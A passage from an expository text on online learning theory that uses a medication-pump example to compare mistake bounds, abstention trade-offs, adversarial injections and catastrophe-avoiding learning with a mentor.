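The mildest adversary draws every request independently from one fixed distribution, which the pump need not know. Under this assumption the cautious pump does remarkably well. It errs only when a new request is higher than every dose already known to be safe and is itself safe. Among the first t requests, each is equally likely to be the highest safe one, so the latest request has that position with probability at most 1/t. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is therefore at most

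1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T

which is about 9.8 for 10,000 requests and 14.4 for a million. All of these mistakes are refusals of safe doses. A midpoint pump, which accepts doses up to halfway between the highest known safe dose and the lowest known unsafe one, can also err when a request is the lowest unsafe dose so far. This roughly doubles its bound, to 18.6 for 10,000 requests.

For a class of VC dimension d, the best bound of this kind is on the order of d · log T expected mistakes. The reasoning is similar, since a suitable learner has at most about a d/t chance of error when it predicts the label of the newest of t inputs from the others.

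A hospital can use the pump's record to check the assumption that requests are independent draws from one distribution. If it holds, the cautious pump should make at most 0.7 mistakes on average between the 10,000th and the 20,000th request, and four or more would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such periods. A steady stream of mistakes is therefore strong evidence against the assumption.

One likely cause is that staff react to the pump. A nurse who tries a lower dose after each refusal and a higher one after each success is searching for the limit. This search resembles the midpoint attack, though the nurse means no harm.

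### Smooth inputs

Smooth inputs fall between independent requests and requests from an unrestricted adversary. The adversary may choose a new distribution in every round, after seeing all previous rounds, but no distribution may give any region more than 1/σ times its baseline probability. If the baseline is uniform on [0, 1] and σ is 0.01, the adversary can confine each round's request to an interval of width 0.01, but no narrower.

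This defeats the midpoint attack after a few rounds. Each mistake by the midpoint pump at least halves the interval in which the limit may lie. After m mistakes the interval has width 2^−m or less, so the next request falls inside it with probability at most 2^−m/σ. The pump can only err on requests inside the interval, so its expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at most

m + T · 2^−m/σ

for any m. With T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, setting m to 20 gives a bound of 21 mistakes. For a million requests it is 28. In general, the bound is about log₂(T/σ).

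The cautious pump does not have this guarantee. An adversary with σ = 0.01 can place 14% of its requests in a strip 0.0014 wide just above the highest dose known to be safe. Each mistake raises that dose by about 0.0007, so over 10,000 rounds the pump wrongly refuses about 1,400 doses. Smoothness therefore restores a small mistake bound only for a pump that sometimes accepts doses not known to be safe.

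The published theory mostly concerns regret because it doesn't assume that some rule fits every label. *Online Learning* (2011) proposed smoothed online learning, using thresholds as the example. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) gives a regret bound of order √(dT · ln(T/σ)), where d is the VC dimension, for adversaries that fix all their distributions in advance. Adaptive adversaries were harder to handle because the standard proof replaces inputs with fresh draws. If each input influences later ones, t replacements create up to 2^t possible continuations, and the bound becomes trivial.

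*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* solves this problem with a coupling, which generates two random processes together so that their outcomes can be compared. One can sample from a smooth distribution by drawing uniformly and keeping each draw with a suitable probability, which takes about 1/σ draws on average for each one kept. With high probability, all T requests lie in a pool of slightly more than T/σ independent uniform draws, however the adversary adapts. A class of finite VC dimension can label such a pool in relatively few ways, so the learner effectively faces a finite class.

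The regret is then of order √(dT · ln(T/(dσ))) + d · ln(T/(dσ)), up to logarithmic factors. For the pump with 10,000 requests and σ = 0.01, this is about 390 excess errors, ignoring those factors and constants, whereas an unrestricted adversary can force 5,000. A nearly matching lower bound shows that, for some classes, no learner can do much better than the upper bound. Plaut and colleagues point out that sublinear regret is possible if a class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.

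Real requests may well violate smoothness with a uniform baseline, because people prefer round numbers. If 5% of requests are for exactly 0.5, that single point has positive probability, and the smoothness condition fails for every σ above zero. Plaut and colleagues note that another baseline can replace the uniform one, so a designer could use past requests to build a baseline that gives extra weight to standard doses. The midpoint pump would then have to split its interval by baseline probability instead of by width.

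A designer can also create smoothness by having the pump shift each request at random by up to 0.005 in either direction before deciding on it. This makes σ 0.01, except at the ends of the scale. The patient then receives a slightly different dose from the one ordered, which may be unacceptable for some drugs.

The pump can also monitor the assumption by measuring the share of requests that fall inside its uncertain interval. If σ is 0.01, that share should be at most 1% once the interval is 0.0001 wide. A larger share suggests that someone is aiming at the boundary.

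### Finite precision

The midpoint attack needs inputs with more and more digits. After 1,000 rounds the interval is about 10⁻³⁰¹ wide, and no hospital device distinguishes doses that finely. Any digital system has a finite number of possible inputs, so the mistake bound is also finite.

Double-precision numbers, the standard 64-bit format, have just under 2⁶² values between 0 and 1. The optimal learner then makes at most 61 mistakes, by the exact formula that Daga and Ramu give for thresholds. To achieve this, it has to divide the list of representable numbers in half, and they are concentrated near zero. The middle entry is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, so the learner begins by treating that value as the dividing line between doses to accept and doses to refuse. A pump that splits its interval by width is more sensible but has a much worse guarantee. An adversary that requests 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on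 can force 1,074 mistakes before it reaches the smallest positive number in the format.

A coarser scale avoids this problem. If the pump delivers only multiples of 0.001, just 1,001 limits differ in effect, and the bound is nine mistakes. With multiples of 0.01, the bound is six. The true limit need not lie on the scale, because a limit of 0.3204 allows the same available doses as a limit of 0.320. The guarantee still fails if safety depends on more than the dose.

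The same reasoning gives a mistake bound for any model stored in a computer, but the bound is rarely useful. A model with b bits of adjustable parameters can express at most 2^b rules, so the halving algorithm makes at most b mistakes, provided that one of those rules is right. For a language model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the bound is 112 billion mistakes. A model on a real machine therefore never has infinite Littlestone dimension, but if its idealized mathematical version does, the bound will depend on how finely the machine represents inputs and parameters.

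### A margin around the limit

If no request comes within a distance γ of the true limit, the midpoint attack has to stop, because the interval between the highest known safe dose and the lowest known unsafe one can't shrink below 2γ. Even if the limit is near the end of the scale, the midpoint pump makes at most log₂(1/γ) mistakes, so at most six when γ = 0.01.

A margin is most valuable when the rule combines many attributes. The classic algorithm for this case, the perceptron, stores one weight per attribute and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. After a mistake, it adds the input to its weights if the correct label was positive and subtracts it otherwise. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the positive inputs from the negative ones, and every input has length at most R and lies at least γ from that hyperplane, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

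The proof compares two ways of measuring the weight vector w after M mistakes:

1. Let u be the vector of length 1 that defines the true boundary. Each correction increases the component of w along u by at least γ, so the length of w is at least Mγ.
2. Each correction increases the squared length of w by at most R², because the perceptron only corrects itself on inputs for which w pointed the wrong way. The length of w is therefore at most R√M.
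3. Together these give Mγ ≤ R√M, and hence M ≤ (R/γ)².

The perceptron's mistake bound does not depend on the number of attributes. With inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes whether a patient's record has ten attributes or ten thousand. It is a poor choice for a single dose scale. It needs a constant second input to represent a cut-off, and with a margin of 0.01 its bound is then 40,000 mistakes, compared with six for the midpoint pump.

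Data can refute a margin assumption but never confirm it. If a safe dose and an unsafe dose are less than 2γ apart, at least one of them lies within γ of the limit, so the assumption is false. A long record without such a pair shows only that nobody has yet requested a dose near the limit. The assumption is especially doubtful for drugs that work best just below the dangerous dose, because doctors have good reason to request doses close to the limit.

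### Requests known in advance

In transductive online learning, the learner sees all the inputs in advance, such as a list of next month's scheduled doses, but sees each correct label only after making the corresponding decision. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) gives the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule but has to predict which days will be busy at passport control.

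They prove that, as the number of inputs n grows, the optimal number of mistakes can behave in only three ways:

- If the VC dimension is infinite, the learner can be wrong on all n inputs.
- If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the number of mistakes grows like log n.
- If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the number of mistakes stays below a constant.

Thresholds on a continuous scale belong to the logarithmic case. A list of 1,000 different doses divides the possible thresholds into 1,001 groups, and all thresholds in a group label the listed doses identically. The halving algorithm, run over these groups, makes at most nine mistakes. For a class of VC dimension d and a list of n points, the same argument gives a bound of order d · log(n/d).

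An adversary that chooses the list can also force nine mistakes. It puts the middle dose first, then the two quarter points, then the four odd eighths, and so on. Although the pump has the full list in advance, each of these groups contains one dose inside the interval that is still uncertain, and the adversary declares the pump's decision on that dose wrong. Announcing the requests therefore doesn't improve the guarantee for a pump with only 1,000 possible limits.

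Other classes benefit more. If the Littlestone dimension is d, the learner makes at most d mistakes without the list. In *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) proved that the list cannot reduce this below order √d, and that for every d some class achieves order √d. A mistake bound of 10,000 might therefore fall to around 100 at best, ignoring constants. Previously, the best known lower bound was of order log d, and the largest known saving was one third.

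The lower bound of about √d mistakes uses an adversary that sometimes passes up a chance to force a mistake. It starts with 2^d rules, one for each path through a mistake tree of depth d. It declares the learner wrong only if each label would keep at least a fraction of about 2^−√d of the surviving rules. Otherwise, it gives the label that most of them support. A forced mistake then shrinks the set of survivors by a factor of at most about 2^√d, and the other rounds barely shrink it. The list of inputs is long enough to narrow the 2^d rules down to one, so the adversary must have forced at least about √d mistakes.

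The learner benefits from seeing the list but gains little from the adversary's commitment to it. Chase and colleagues note that an adversary who fixes the list but keeps it hidden can still force d mistakes from a deterministic learner, because the adversary can simulate the learner beforehand. A randomized learner still makes d/2 mistakes on average.

In a hospital, the assumption fails whenever someone requests an unscheduled dose, but each such request can add at most one mistake. A pump with 1,000 scheduled doses and 20 unscheduled ones makes at most 29 mistakes.

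### Adversaries with limited computing power

Standard mistake bounds allow an adversary unlimited computation, which no real attacker has. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, show that limiting the adversary's computation can greatly reduce the number of mistakes it can force. They construct a class of rules on n-bit inputs for which an unlimited adversary can force at least 2^n/2 mistakes, or more than 500 million for 30-bit inputs. An adversary that is a circuit of s logic gates, with s at least n, can force only on the order of s · log s mistakes.

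The class is defined by a random set containing about half of all inputs. A rule in the class may label inputs in the set in any way but must label all others 0. The learner predicts 0 unless it has already seen the input with label 1, so it errs only once on each input that the adversary labels 1, and all those inputs must belong to the set. For any fixed circuit, the probability that k different inputs all belong to the set is 2^−k, and the number of circuits with s gates is limited. Once k is well above s · log s, it is very unlikely that any circuit of that size can find k different inputs in the set.

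Limiting the adversary's computing power does not help with thresholds. The midpoint attack takes one addition and one division by two per round, so any adversary that can handle b binary digits can force b mistakes. A limit on computing power helps only by limiting precision, and the designer can do that more reliably by using a coarser scale.

Even where the assumption helps, it can be fragile. For every s, Blanc and colleagues construct another class in which an adversary of size s can force only order s · log s mistakes, but a moderately larger one can force 2^n/4, so a designer who underestimates the adversary's size by that much loses practically all of the protection.

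### Comparing the assumptions

A designer doesn't always have to choose one assumption in advance. On a scale with steps of 0.001, the midpoint pump makes at most nine mistakes against any adversary, and at most six if a margin of 0.01 also holds. It can benefit from γ, σ or the distribution of requests without being given any of them. The cautious pump has a good guarantee only if requests are independent or the scale has very few steps. A margin doesn't help it, because an adversary can raise the requests in tiny steps while staying far below the limit, and the pump wrongly refuses every one. All figures below assume that some limit fits every label. Figures that depend on the number of requests are for 10,000 requests unless the table gives another number.

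| Assumption | Bound for thresholds | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | No bound: a mistake in every round, or in half of them on average if the pump randomizes | – |
| Independent requests | 9.8 expected mistakes for the cautious pump, 18.6 for the midpoint pump | Mistakes continue at a steady rate |
| Smooth inputs, σ = 0.01 | 21 expected mistakes | Too many requests fall in the uncertain interval |
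| Finite precision | 61 mistakes for double precision, 9 for steps of 0.001 | The same dose is safe once and unsafe another time |
| Margin of 0.01 | 6 mistakes | A safe and an unsafe dose are less than 0.02 apart |
| 1,000 requests known in advance | 9 mistakes | Someone requests a dose that isn't on the list |
| Adversary limited to b binary digits | b mistakes | A request has more than b digits |

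## Trading mistakes for "I don't know"

So far the pump has had to accept or refuse every request. In a hospital, it could also refer requests it can't classify to a pharmacist, whose decision serves as the correct label. This way the pump never has to make a mistake. But if an adversary chooses the requests, the pump may have to refer thousands of them, and on a continuous scale the number has no limit.

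### Learning without a single mistake

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, formalized this idea as the KWIK model, named after the paper's title. In each round the learner either predicts or abstains by answering "I don't know", and if it abstains, it receives the correct label. A single wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure. Learners are judged by the largest number of abstentions an adversary can force. Li and colleagues had reinforcement learning in mind, where an agent's choices affect what it sees next, so they wanted guarantees that hold for any sequence of inputs.

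The simplest KWIK learner predicts only when all surviving rules agree. Suppose the pump's limit is one of 10,000 values, from 0.0001 to 1.0000. The pump accepts a dose that every surviving limit permits, refuses a dose that none permits, and otherwise abstains. Whenever it abstains, the surviving limits disagree, so the answer removes at least one of them, and the pump can abstain at most 9,999 times.

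An adversary can force all 9,999 abstentions by requesting doses of 1.0000, then 0.9999, then 0.9998 and so on, all of them unsafe. Each answer rules out only the highest remaining limit. No other learner could abstain less often without risking a mistake, because both labels are still possible in each of these rounds. Halving would make at most 13 mistakes on the same scale.

For some classes the difference is exponential. Suppose a drug is safe only for patients who have every required attribute, and nobody knows which of the n recorded attributes are required. Li and colleagues note that a learner that refuses the drug whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 attributes, that is at most 41 needless refusals against about a million abstentions, ignoring constants. The whole gap arises because the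 KWIK model forbids a needless refusal as strictly as a fatal overdose.

### What one permitted mistake is worth

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, relaxed the model to allow the learner up to k mistakes. For the pump with 10,000 limits, allowing one mistake reduces the abstentions from 9,999 to fewer than 200. The pump counts how many surviving limits permit the requested dose and how many forbid it. It abstains if both groups contain at least 100 limits, and otherwise follows the larger group.

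Each abstention removes at least 100 limits whichever label is correct, so the pump abstains at most 100 times before its first mistake. That mistake eliminates the larger group and leaves at most 99 limits. From then on, the pump predicts only when all remaining limits give the same label, so it abstains at most 98 more times.

A cut-off that falls over time works better still. At first the pump predicts whenever the smaller group has at most 140 limits, and this number drops by one after each abstention. If the pump errs after j abstentions, at most 140 − j limits remain and it abstains at most 139 − j more times, so mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 140. If it never errs, its successive abstentions remove at least 141, 140, 139, ... limits, so the list runs out before the 140th abstention.

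Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a well-known puzzle. A player has a few identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the only safe method is to try every floor from the bottom up. With two, the player can skip floors with the first egg and, once it breaks, use the second to check only the floors skipped since the last successful drop. In a 100-floor building, the second egg cuts the worst case from 100 drops to 14. The pump's mistake corresponds to the broken egg, and a learner allowed k mistakes corresponds to a player with k + 1 eggs.

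For any finite class of N rules, Sayedi and colleagues show that (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions are enough. For thresholds, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give the exact optimum. The worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions is the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ N

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. With N = 10,000 the formula gives these values:

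| Mistakes permitted | Mistakes plus abstentions, worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 140 |
| 2 | 39 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 14 |
| 7 to 13 | 13 |

Halving allows 13 mistakes and no abstentions. A designer can reduce the permitted mistakes to seven without raising the total number of mistakes and abstentions. Reducing them from two to one adds about 100 rounds to that total, and reducing them from one to zero adds nearly 10,000.

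These learners have to count the surviving rules, which is impractical for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues also describe a fast method for the earlier example, in which any one of several unknown risk factors makes a dose unsafe. The learner sorts attributes into known risk factors, cleared attributes and undecided ones. It refuses if the patient has a known risk factor and accepts if all the patient's attributes are cleared. Otherwise, if exactly one attribute is undecided, it abstains, and the correct answer shows whether that attribute is a risk factor. If two or more are undecided, it refuses, and if that refusal is wrong, it clears them all. With 1,000 attributes, it makes at most 500 mistakes, and mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 1,000. Winnow's bound for three risk factors was only 61 mistakes, but up to 29 of those could be wrong acceptances, whereas this learner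 never wrongly accepts.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula for thresholds is a special case of a quantity they define for every class. They take a mistake tree and, at each branching point, mark one of the two labels as the adversary's answer if the learner abstains. If the learner predicts, the adversary declares the prediction wrong, as before. The paths no longer need equal length. The extended Littlestone dimension for k mistakes is the largest m for which some such tree forces every learner that makes at most k mistakes to have at least m mistakes and abstentions in total.

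This number is the lowest total that any deterministic learner can guarantee. The learner that achieves it computes the largest dimension that could remain after accepting, refusing or abstaining, and picks the option with the smallest result. When k equals the ordinary Littlestone dimension d, the extended dimension is also d. When k is 0, it gives the exact number of abstentions in the KWIK model for two labels without noise. Li and colleagues had listed finding such a dimension as an open problem.

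For limits on a continuous scale, the extended dimension is infinite for every finite k. The midpoint attack still works, and a pump that has used up its permitted mistakes must abstain in every later round.

Abstentions can't always replace mistakes, even when the mistake bound is tiny. Suppose again that a fault makes exactly one setting between 0 and 1 dangerous. A learner that is allowed one mistake never needs to abstain, but if it is allowed none, it has to abstain on every new setting, without end, because any of them could be the dangerous one.

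The same difficulty arises when no rule fits perfectly. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that if the true labels may differ from the best rule on up to l inputs, a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain without limit, even if the class contains only one rule, because every new input might be an exception. Unless a hospital can rule out exceptional doses, no finite number of calls to the on-call pharmacist can guarantee that its pump makes no mistakes.

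### An attacker among ordinary requests

All of this assumes an adversary that controls every request. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a setting where the adversary controls only some of them. Ordinary requests are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but an attacker may insert any number of others among them, and the learner never finds out which are which. The attacker can't falsify labels, so one rule in the class still fits every label. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on ordinary requests.

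Under these rules, a pump that never errs does well even on a continuous scale. It abstains only on doses between the highest known safe one and the lowest known unsafe one. As with the midpoint pump on independent requests, the nth ordinary request falls in that gap with probability at most 2/n, and inserted requests can only narrow the gap. The expected number of abstentions over 10,000 ordinary requests is therefore at most 18.6, the same as the bound on the midpoint pump's expected mistakes. Goel and colleagues state a similar bound of 2 log T.

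Much of this result comes from not counting abstentions on inserted requests. If an attacker inserts 5,000 midpoints, the pump abstains on all of them and a pharmacist has to decide each one, but none of these abstentions counts. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the model can only treat the children's requests as inserted, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often the pump leaves those decisions to the staff.

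A ban on mistakes also leads to many abstentions again if the drug has a minimum useful dose as well as a maximum. Until one acceptable dose is known, a narrow acceptable range could lie almost anywhere, so a pump that may not make mistakes abstains on every new dose. Goel and colleagues suggest predicting the label that both neighbours share. The pump then refuses a dose that lies between two known unacceptable ones. If that refusal is wrong, the pump has found the range, so this mistake can happen only once. Allowing it reduces the counted abstentions to the order of log T.

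#### When the learner knows the distribution

If the learner has the distribution of ordinary requests, it can measure its uncertainty. The pump uses the probability p that an ordinary request falls in the uncertain interval. While p is at least 1/T, the pump predicts, giving the answer that, if wrong, would narrow the interval to its less probable part. Once p falls below 1/T, it abstains. Each mistake at least halves p, so over T = 10,000 rounds the pump makes at most 14 mistakes and on average at most one counted abstention, whatever the attacker inserts.

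Goel and colleagues extended this approach to every class of finite VC dimension d. Their learner measures the probability that the surviving rules could label k fresh ordinary requests in every possible way, working down from k = d to k = 1. It makes at most d² log T expected mistakes and 6d counted abstentions. The VC dimension thus plays the role that the Littlestone dimension plays against an unrestricted adversary. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected inaccuracies in the original proofs and extended the analysis of thresholds to randomly wrong labels.

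In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues removed a factor of d by combining all values of k into a single measure (*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*). Over T rounds, their learner makes at most d · log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes and, in expectation, at most two counted abstentions. For a range of acceptable doses, where d is 2, that is at most 64 mistakes over 10,000 rounds.

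#### When it does not

Without knowledge of the distribution, the total of mistakes and counted abstentions can be much higher. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that for some classes of VC dimension 1, this total must reach the order of √T. To illustrate their construction, suppose drug codes form a tree in which each code has 100 subcodes, and the forbidden codes form a single path from top to bottom. Over 10,000 rounds, requests arrive in 100 blocks. Each block is drawn from the subcodes of one forbidden code, one level further down the tree than the block before. One block, chosen at random, consists of ordinary requests, and the attacker inserts all the others.

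Until the forbidden subcode in a block turns up, a learner that predicts "allowed" is wrong about once in 100 rounds. An abstention counts with probability 1/100, the chance that this block is the ordinary one. Either choice adds about 0.01 expected mistakes or counted abstentions per round, or on the order of 100 in total. This result does not hold for thresholds, as the pump with 18.6 abstentions shows, so a designer has to consider the particular class, not only its VC dimension.

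Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for every class of finite VC dimension, if the attacker fixes the inserted requests in advance. The total was of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d. Blanchard and colleagues reduced it to √(dT), which is optimal up to a constant factor. Their learner can also make about T^α mistakes and about d · T^(1−α) counted abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. With a million requests and d = 1, a designer could choose about 1,000 of each, or about 100 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions. Nearly the same guarantee holds if the label stays hidden after an abstention, which a later section covers.

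An attacker who reacts to earlier requests is harder to handle. The proofs rely on ordinary requests being equally likely to arrive in any order, and that reasoning fails if a different order would have changed the attacker's choices. Blanchard and colleagues have a bound for rules that compare a weighted sum of p attributes with a cut-off, but it includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T, where T is the number of requests. With two attributes and 10,000 requests, that term exceeds two million, ignoring constant factors, so the bound is useless at that scale. Yu and Blanchard left open whether any comparable guarantee holds for all classes of finite VC dimension.

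### Inferring unanswered cases from answered ones

The pump with 10,000 limits had to abstain so often because each answer could rule out as little as one limit. Under a stronger assumption about the rules, a few answers can settle infinitely many cases. Li and colleagues use linear functions as an example. Suppose the right dose is a weighted sum of three patient attributes, with unknown weights. If a patient with attributes (1, 1, 1) needs 3 units and a patient with (1, 0, 0) needs 1 unit, the pump can calculate without asking that a patient with (0, 1, 1) needs 2. It has to ask only about patients whose attributes are not a linear combination of earlier ones, which happens at most three times with three attributes and at most d times with d attributes.

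This works so well because the answers are exact. With noisy answers, the bound grows to the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the desired accuracy. Li and colleagues' learner needs about 26,500 answers to learn even a single probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence.

The inference is also valid only if the right dose is a weighted sum of the attributes. If it isn't, the pump will compute wrong doses without asking the mentor. A designer who can't justify assuming linearity might accept a weaker assumption, such as local generalization, under which the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a nearby input. A later section builds a learner using local generalization. That learner still takes some risk whenever it acts without asking, so the designer has to know how much harm each kind of error can do.

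## When the number of mistakes is the wrong measure

A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds has an error rate of only 0.1%. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a death, the chance that no one dies in those million rounds is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal when errors are irreparable, even if the error rate falls. A learner that makes √T mistakes over T rounds has sublinear regret, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of death, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds and almost no chance of surviving a million.

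Counting mistakes can also rank two learners in the wrong order. In the worst case, the halving pump gives nine overdoses and the cautious pump makes 999 needless refusals. If an overdose kills with probability 1% and a needless refusal with probability 1 in 100,000, the chance of no deaths is 91% with the halving pump and 99% with the cautious pump. The cautious pump is the better choice unless a needless refusal kills more often than about once in 11,000 cases.

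### Why trial and error fails

A learner usually finds out what an action does by trying it. Many algorithms even favor uncertain actions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that this strategy assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two untried actions. One leads forever to high reward and the other to low reward, and nothing indicates which is which. A hospital version would be a poisoned patient and two unlabelled vials, one holding the antidote and the other a lethal drug. Whatever method the learner uses to choose, even a coin flip, it will choose wrongly with probability at least one half in at least one of the two possible arrangements. It then finds out what the action does,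 but too late to use the information. Giving neither vial doesn't help, because the patient needs the antidote.

Theorists have mostly avoided this problem by assuming that the environment resets periodically, that the learner can always return to any earlier situation, or that it knows a safe policy from the start. Another approach is to judge a learner only against the best that anyone could still do from its current position. A learner in Hell performs optimally by that standard, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

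Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a learner can meet that standard and still be destroyed. They considered agents that are guaranteed, in every environment with computable probabilities, to approach the best behavior available from their current situation. Such an agent can never permanently rule out that some neglected course of action is better, so it has to keep trying everything. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something that destroys it with at least some fixed probability, it will eventually be destroyed. Their theorem is that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that after some point it has no recognizable opportunity left to destroy itself.

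The theorem assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It describes only what happens eventually, so it doesn't show that a particular system will fail while it is in use. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent in a dangerous environment should leave exploration to a mentor.

### The product of payoffs

Plaut and colleagues' model for avoiding catastrophe also relies on a mentor. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or queries the mentor. If it queries, it finds out what the mentor would do and does the same. For the pump, the mentor is the pharmacist.

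Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs:

survival = (payoff in round 1) × (payoff in round 2) × … × (payoff in round T)

Suppose the payoff in each round is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that it has avoided catastrophe so far. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, even if the risks in different rounds aren't independent. The usual objective in online learning is the sum of payoffs. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in 1,000,000 rounds, with a 1% risk of catastrophe from each mistake, has a sum of 999,990 out of a possible 1,000,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout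 is about 0.00004.

The learner never observes its payoffs. A real pump can detect whether a patient died, but not whether the dose carried a risk of 0.1% or none, and a dose with that risk nearly always appears harmless. Unlike in the basic prediction game, the mentor's answers are the only feedback, so the pump learns nothing more once it stops asking.

Regret compares the learner with the mentor on the same inputs:

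regret = ln(mentor's survival) − ln(learner's survival)

With a regret of R, the learner's chance of survival is the mentor's multiplied by e^−R. A regret of 0.01 means that the learner survives 99% as often as the mentor, and a regret of 10 means that it survives 0.005% as often. The logarithm matters when even the mentor is unlikely to survive. Over 10,000 rounds, a mentor with a 0.1% risk per round survives with probability 0.005%. If a learner has ten times that risk in every round, its survival probability is lower by less than 0.005 percentage points, but its regret as defined here is about 90.

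The mentor's policy has to stay fixed, but it need not be the best possible as long as its payoff never falls below some positive number. A pump that perfectly copies a careless pharmacist has zero regret, so low regret guarantees safety only if the mentor is safe. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should build the system.

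They ask for a learner that meets two demands:

- Its regret must be subconstant, meaning that the total over all T rounds approaches zero as T grows.
- Its queries must be sublinear, meaning that the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. A pump can achieve zero regret by referring every dose to the pharmacist, or take up none of the pharmacist's time by referring none.

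Regret is subconstant when the total over a whole run is smaller for learners set up for longer horizons. Within a single run, the total doesn't shrink, because with a perfectly safe mentor each additional round can only add to it. For example, a pump set up for 10,000 requests might have a total regret of 0.1, and one set up for 100 million requests a total of 0.01. The second pump has to be stricter from the first round about when it acts without asking, but it can ask more questions in total because they are spread over more rounds.

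Replacing the sum with the product does not by itself make the goal this strict. Plaut and colleagues note that earlier work on products of payoffs proved only sublinear regret bounds, which ensure that the average chance of catastrophe per round goes to zero, but not that the total does. Their results also hold for the sum, as long as the goal is still for total regret to go to zero. The learner with 1,000 mistakes falls 10 short of the maximum sum, which is tiny as a share of a million but far from zero.

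### Local generalization

If an answer from the pharmacist applied only to the exact dose in question, a pump on a continuous scale would almost never be able to use it again. The model therefore assumes local generalization, which limits the harm of applying an answer to a nearby input. Suppose the mentor has answered for input x′ and the learner now faces x. Taking the mentor's action for x′ changes the payoff, compared with taking the mentor's action for x, by at most

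L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. Say that L is 1, the pharmacist has accepted a dose of 0.300, and someone now requests 0.302. The pharmacist might refuse this dose, but accepting it lowers the chance of getting through the round by at most 0.2 percentage points compared with the pharmacist's own decision. With L = 100, the same bound is 20 percentage points, and an answer provides no protection at all beyond a distance of 0.01.

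For a pump with a single limit, local generalization means that the danger of a mistake has to increase gradually with distance from the limit on both sides. With L = 1 and a perfectly safe pharmacist, a dose 0.01 above the limit may kill at most 1% of the time, and the same bound applies to refusing a dose 0.01 below it. The assumption fails if the danger jumps suddenly, for example because a tube bursts as soon as the flow exceeds a certain rate.

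Plaut and colleagues show that local generalization follows from two conditions that are more familiar: the payoff of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the mentor always chooses the safest action. Moving from x to x′ and back changes an action's payoff by at most L times the distance each way, and the mentor's action at x′ is at least as safe there as any other, so local generalization holds with constant 2L.

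Whether two inputs count as close depends on how the designer represents them. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, if a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably is too. If the risk of cancer did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good representation would treat the two spots as dissimilar. This flexibility makes the assumption easier to satisfy but harder to check, because a designer who doesn't know where the risk jumps can't easily choose a representation that separates the two sides. Their method doesn't require the value of L, only a way to measure how far an input is from relevant earlier queries.

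The midpoint attack forces a mistake in every round of the ordinary game, but local generalization can keep the risk from such mistakes small. Suppose the pump asks the pharmacist about the first 40 midpoints. The gap between the highest dose the pharmacist has accepted and the lowest one refused is then about 10⁻¹² wide. If the pump stops asking and copies the answer for either neighbor, it may be wrong in every later round, so the number of mistakes is still unbounded. But with L = 1 each mistake adds a risk of at most 10⁻¹², and a million of them add a total risk of less than one in a million. Other sequences of requests narrow the gap more slowly, so 40 questions are not always enough.

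### Too many unrelated cases

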